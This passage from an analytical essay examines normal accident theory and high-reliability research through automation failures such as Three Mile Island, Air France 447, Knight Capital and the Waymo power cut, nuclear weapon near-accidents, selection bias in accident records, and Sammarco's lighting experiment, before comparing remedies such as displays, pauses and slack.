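No case clearly shows lost skill. Accident records are poorly suited to showing it, because an investigator would need a measurement of the same people's skill from years earlier, and none of these inquiries had one. The evidence for step 2 therefore comes almost entirely from experiments with pilots, doctors and programmers.

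Step 3 is mostly disputed because somebody usually knew about the weakness beforehand, as with the iced speed probes and Spain's high voltage, but people still had to deal with the result. The step would fit the cases better if it referred to situations designers had not provided for, foreseen or not.

The marks for step 5 depend on how broadly the system is defined. At Three Mile Island and on the three airliners, problems spread from part to part but stayed within the plant or the aircraft.

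### Who could not follow the system, and how long they had

At Three Mile Island, in Ohio, at Knight and in the cockpits, the people operating the system could not follow it. In the 737 MAX case, neither could the chief project engineer or the regulator. During the flash crash, nobody was responsible for the market as a whole, and in San Francisco the people who understood the system least were firefighters, who did not work for Waymo.

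Complexity explains less of this opacity than Perrow's theory suggests. It was the main obstacle at Amazon and in the flash crash, where the interactions between programs were hard to understand. But Boeing left MCAS out of the manual, and the staff at Three Mile Island, FirstEnergy and Knight lacked a gauge or warning that their companies could have added fairly cheaply. Perrow's defenders can reasonably answer that people have more to overlook in a system with more parts, but that makes it hard to tell neglect from complexity after an accident.

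The time people had to respond varied widely. Spanish operators had less than a minute between the start of the final rise in voltage and the first major disconnection. The Air France crew had four minutes and 23 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact, Knight's staff had 45 minutes, and FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had an hour. Amazon's engineers worked for more than half a day. A working alarm would have given FirstEnergy's operators time to act, but the Spanish operators would have been too late even if they had understood the problem perfectly.

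Simple automatic devices would probably have helped in at least four cases: self-switching reactors in Spain, load shedding at low voltage in Ohio, a limit on the router's orders at Knight, and a rule at Amazon against deleting the plan in use. On the 737 MAX, weaker automation would have been safer, since the first version of MCAS could do little harm. Amazon's engineers ended one stage of their outage by turning off an automatic failover. On Air France 447, the amount of automation seems to have mattered less than how it handed over control, which was by listing the lost systems without an explanation.

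### Why accidents alone cannot show that opacity is dangerous

These cases cannot establish that opacity raises the risk of failure, since they were all included only because something went wrong. Measuring the risk also requires counting the opaque systems that kept working.

Suppose there are 1,000 plants, of which 700 are opaque to their operators. In one year ten plants have a serious accident, and seven of them are opaque. A researcher who reads only the accident reports finds opacity in 70 per cent of them and may well blame it for the accidents. But 693 of the 990 plants without an accident are opaque, which is also 70 per cent. The risk is 1 per cent at both kinds of plant, so opacity has made no difference.

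The same ten accident reports would look identical if opacity were more or less common among the other plants.

| Opaque plants in 1,000 | Risk at opaque plants | Risk at clear plants | Apparent effect of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7 in 400 (1.75%) | 3 in 600 (0.5%) | Risk is 3.5 times as high |
| 700 | 7 in 700 (1%) | 3 in 300 (1%) | None |
| 900 | 7 in 900 (0.8%) | 3 in 100 (3%) | Risk is about a quarter as high |

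Accident reports do not contain the number in the left-hand column. Investigators also look much harder for confusion after a crash than anyone does after an uneventful day, so opacity seems more typical of failure than it is.

Aviation has gone furthest in collecting the missing information. PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers that included Sarter and Woods, reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports by pilots and controllers. It compared them with data from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers sat in the cockpit and recorded errors, including harmless ones.

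Investigators had identified poor coordination between the pilots in over 60 per cent of the accidents. But the observers found that crews on ordinary flights also often skipped cross-checks, and that this rarely affected the aircraft's path. Listing a missed check in an accident report therefore does not explain the accident. Nor does the finding show that the checks are useless, because a check that prevents a crash once in a million flights would look pointless in a sample of 9,155.

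The group also analysed more than 2,200 observers' accounts of flights on which the crew's use of automation had been either poor or outstanding. During climbs and descents, the way pilots used the automation's modes contributed to over 40 per cent of the poor ratings. Some crews became confused even though they called out each mode correctly. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out in advance what the automation would do, and had briefed each other in more depth than the procedures required. These findings support the idea behind step 1, that being able to predict the machine matters. Comparing good flights with bad ones also avoids the worst of the selection problem. But the ratings are still opinions, and an observer who saw mode trouble would naturally give a poor rating for it.

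Fleet accident rates also avoid selection bias, since they include flights that landed safely, but they combine the effects of opacity with those of every other difference between old and new aircraft.

### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

Perrow's theory grew out of a failure, but in 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, they were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown for the Marines; Karlene Roberts, a psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist who later wrote *Trapped in the Net*. La Porte got the team aboard two navy aircraft carriers.

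In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) conceded that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory, but they thought a few organisations were exceptions. They chose three, which were the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, air traffic control, and flight operations on aircraft carriers. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches the plane.

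Later researchers condensed the findings into five habits, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarises in a short note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). The organisations he describes treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They keep several interpretations of an event open, always have a few people who follow the whole operation, and practise improvising. They also let anyone raise an alarm and halt the work.

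Sagan listed the points on which Perrow's supporters and the high-reliability researchers disagree, and *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces his list. High-reliability researchers hold that backups can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, while Perrow's supporters say backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. High-reliability researchers also trust constant training and learning from mistakes. Perrow's supporters reply that nobody can train for an emergency they have not imagined, and that people who fear blame report their mistakes badly.

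Each side has examples. The Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan failed in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, added as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. On the other side, the American navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and only seven in 2015. But these are counts, not rates, and the navy also introduced angled decks, steam catapults and mirrors to guide landings in that period, so good organisation does not explain all of the improvement.

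In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise both camps. They point out that the Berkeley team chose organisations because they were safe. This is the selection problem in reverse, since the same habits may be just as common in organisations that fail.

They also argue that the field sites were not the kind of system Perrow had in mind. Controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. The researchers visited the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights in bad weather. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) concludes that the safety of such loosely coupled systems, if anything, supports Perrow. I find no good answer to this in the high-reliability researchers' descriptions,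 which stress that the staff understood their technology almost completely.

Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that most hazardous work could go wrong at any second, so almost any organisation would pass this test, even one with daily accidents. Comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same period would be fairer.

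War is a harder test of reliability than peacetime exercises. Dulac and colleagues take the USS Vincennes's mistaken attack on an airliner as evidence that combat undermines reliable performance. Dietterich, citing the writer Paul Scharre, reports that the navy adopted high-reliability practices on cruisers of that type after the attack. Without error rates from before and after the change, nobody can tell how much difference the practices made.

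### Sagan's nuclear near-accidents

Sagan based his study of American nuclear weapons on formerly secret archives. His conference summary, *Limits of safety*, names three conditions that limit how safe such organisations can be. Adding safety devices to a complex system often produces hidden common-mode failures, tight coupling causes one failure to trigger others, and people's loyalty to their own unit stops them learning from accidents.

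Sagan devotes a chapter of *The Limits of Safety* to the crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The air force kept a bomber near the early-warning radar at Thule as a backup, so that its crew could report whether the base was still there if commanders lost contact with the radar. If the aircraft had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost both the radar and its backup, much as they would have in a Soviet attack.

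Borrie gives an example of divided loyalties. In the 1970s the air force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

Leveson and colleagues reply that near-accidents fit either theory. A list of incidents does fit both, but the details of an incident can favour one. In 1961 a bomber released two nuclear bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Borrie, one of them began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safeguard had failed.

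Suppose a bomb has four independent safeguards, each of which fails in one accident out of ten. Exactly three of the four would fail in about one accident in 280. The chance of this happening within the first ten accidents is under 4 per cent, so if it did happen, the safeguards would probably be weaker or less independent than their designers thought. Near-accidents are therefore evidence about risk if investigators record how many safeguards were left.

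Borrie also reprints a list, compiled by the research institute Chatham House, of 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. Only three began with a technical fault or with test data in a warning system. Most of the others grew out of crises, misread exercises or poor communication. The list is good evidence that nuclear deterrence is dangerous, but much of that danger has little to do with opaque machines.

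### Whether Perrow's theory could be proved wrong

According to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), Perrow replied to his critics that some accidents follow from the nature of the system and will happen whether or not its staff adopt high-reliability practices. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) gives two reasons why it is hard to see what could refute this claim. First, a normal accident may still happen at a plant however long it has run safely. Second, whether an event counts as a normal accident depends on how the analyst defines the system, which is also why step 5 was left disputed for the airliners.

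Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory because, even if it is a truism, most designers do not act on it. That is sensible advice, but a regulator cannot use a truism to decide which of two designs is safer.

The objection about time would not apply if the theory included an accident rate, but Perrow did not give one. Suppose the theory predicted one system accident for every 100 years that a plant of a certain type operates. Fifty such plants running for 20 years would have ten on average, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000, so a record with no system accidents would refute the prediction.

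The objection about definitions is harder to answer. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from its accidents, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". Leveson and colleagues argue that his ranking also fits the record poorly. He rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as both complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He ranked manufacturing and mining much lower, though accidents at refineries and mines have killed many people. This criticism shows that his ranking is a poor guide to overall danger, but it is only partly fair, because Perrow was explaining one rare type of accident and a mine can be deadly for simple reasons.

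Even the Three Mile Island accident, which inspired Perrow's theory, has another explanation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that staff there had handled years of small faults with improvised workarounds, which gradually became standard practice. The paper presents this explanation as complementary to Perrow's, but an accident that fits both theories cannot be strong evidence for either.

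Oil refineries provide a better test, because there are many of them and they record their leaks. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budgets as well as from the process.

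*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) summarises Wolf's earlier dissertation, which estimated each refinery's complexity from its process units, pipes and connection points. Complex, tightly coupled refineries had more releases, fires and explosions. This measure avoids Perrow's circularity, since anyone can count pipes without knowing about the accidents. But a refinery with more pipes also has more places to leak, even if its parts never interact in surprising ways, so a convincing test would have to compare refineries of similar size.

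### An experiment with office lights

John Sammarco, an engineer at the US government's institute for occupational safety, worked on computerised mining machines, some of which had moved without warning and injured people. He wanted to measure a design's complexity, in Perrow's sense, before anyone built it.

He started with a diagram of a system's requirements, in which each point is a quantity, such as a sensor reading or the state of a lamp, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. He proposed 15 measures of such a diagram. One is the number of independent paths, which equals the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus two. Four points in a chain have three arrows and so one path (3 − 4 + 2). Adding an arrow from the first point to the last makes two paths. Other measures count how many quantities depend on a single point, which indicates how far one fault could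 spread.

Thirty-two volunteers from the institute operated a simulated office lighting system that adjusted the lights for sunlight, dimmed them when the room was empty and let the user override it. Everyone carried out three tasks with a complex version and with a simpler one, in an order that varied between two groups. After each task they rated the system from 1 to 5 on how predictable it was, how easily they could observe its state and how usable it was. Observers who did not know the purpose of the study took notes, which made up 30 per cent of each score.

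| Median score, tasks 1 to 3 | Complex version | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 2.42, 2.50, 2.64 | 4.38, 4.67, 4.95 |
| Observability | 3.79, 3.99, 4.14 | 4.38, 4.60, 5.00 |
| Usability | 3.75, 4.00, 4.04 | 4.67, 4.50, 4.25 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the gap in predictability was by far the largest. People could still see fairly well what the complex system was doing, but they had trouble predicting what it would do next. Airline pilots describe automation surprises in much the same way.

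Five of the 15 measures were related to the scores. The strongest correlation, 0.54, was with the number of independent paths around the most important points. But the experiment included only six combinations of version and task, far too few to separate the effects of 15 measures, so it cannot establish which of them a designer should watch.

The study has other weaknesses. Sammarco measured what people thought of the system, not whether they could predict it correctly. One usability question asked them to rate the task's complexity, which makes a link between usability and complexity partly automatic. He also discarded the answers of four volunteers who had given almost everything top marks while the observers' notes suggested otherwise. That may have been right, but it removed people who reported no difference between the versions. Most participants were technical staff, and the confusing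 light switch in the study was only a mild problem.

The experiment therefore provides modest support for step 1, with complexity that the researcher controlled instead of inferring from an accident. It did not test Perrow's main claim, because it did not measure tight coupling and nothing in it could fail dangerously.

### Comparing the remedies

The proposed remedies act on different steps, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

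| Remedy | Steps it addresses | Best evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better displays | 1 | Fewer crashes of working aircraft into terrain | Too much information |
| Manual practice | 2 | Studies of how pilots' skills fade | Cannot cover unimagined emergencies |
| Independent checks | 3, 5 | Losses where a simple limit was missing | People stop checking reliable machines |
| Pauses | 4, 5 | Recovery after the trading halt of 2010, though its cause is disputed | Impossible in flight |
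| Slack | 4, 5 | Air traffic control, Wolf's refineries | Lower efficiency |
| Fuller automation | 3, 4 | Accident rates of newer jets and Waymo cars | Many units can fail together |

Better displays have worked well where designers know what people need to see. PARC/CAST agree with Airbus that terrain warnings have made crashes into the ground much rarer. But several manufacturers told the group that they can now display more information than a pilot can absorb. A vivid picture of the terrain can also mislead if the data behind it are wrong, because people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe.

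Manual practice is popular, but there is little proof that it prevents accidents. The pilots in Casner's study who had practised with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest. Practice at managing the automation may be more useful. PARC/CAST cites a Boeing survey in which 61 per cent of pilots had repeatedly struggled with the flight management computer in their first six months on a new type of aircraft, and only 25 per cent felt that training had prepared them well. ACT ARC (2017), another American aviation committee, wants airlines to write procedures for when automation disconnects unexpectedly, as it did on Air France 447.

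Independent checks work best when they do not depend on knowing the cause of a failure. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without listing every way a ship might sink. A limit on Knight's orders would have worked in the same way. Checks by people are less dependable. PARC/CAST found that pilots cross-check less as equipment becomes more reliable, and one airline was trying to train its crews to be more suspicious.

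People also need time to check a system's output, and pauses can provide it. Dietterich cites South Wales police, who used face recognition at 15 public events. It correctly identified 234 wanted people but raised 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms were wrong. Staff at an event have time to examine each alarm before anyone acts on it, but an officer with a body camera who faces a possibly armed suspect does not, and Dietterich thinks nobody should use the technology in that situation.

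Slack gives people time without stopping anything. Air traffic controllers create it by keeping aircraft far apart, which reduces the number of landings per hour. Wolf's results suggest that a company can lose slack through budget cuts, even if its technology stays the same. Leveson and colleagues add that engineers can often remove a hazard instead of guarding against it, by simplifying the design or replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. They consider this cheaper and more effective than adding backups, though a simpler system may do less.

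Fuller automation has the best evidence for reducing ordinary accidents, and it is the only remedy that works when a failure develops within seconds, as in Spain. It means people are needed less often, but the remaining need is uneven. Waymo needed few helpers on a normal day and far more than it had on the evening of the power cut. A company that automates further should therefore base its staffing and training on its worst days rather than its average ones.
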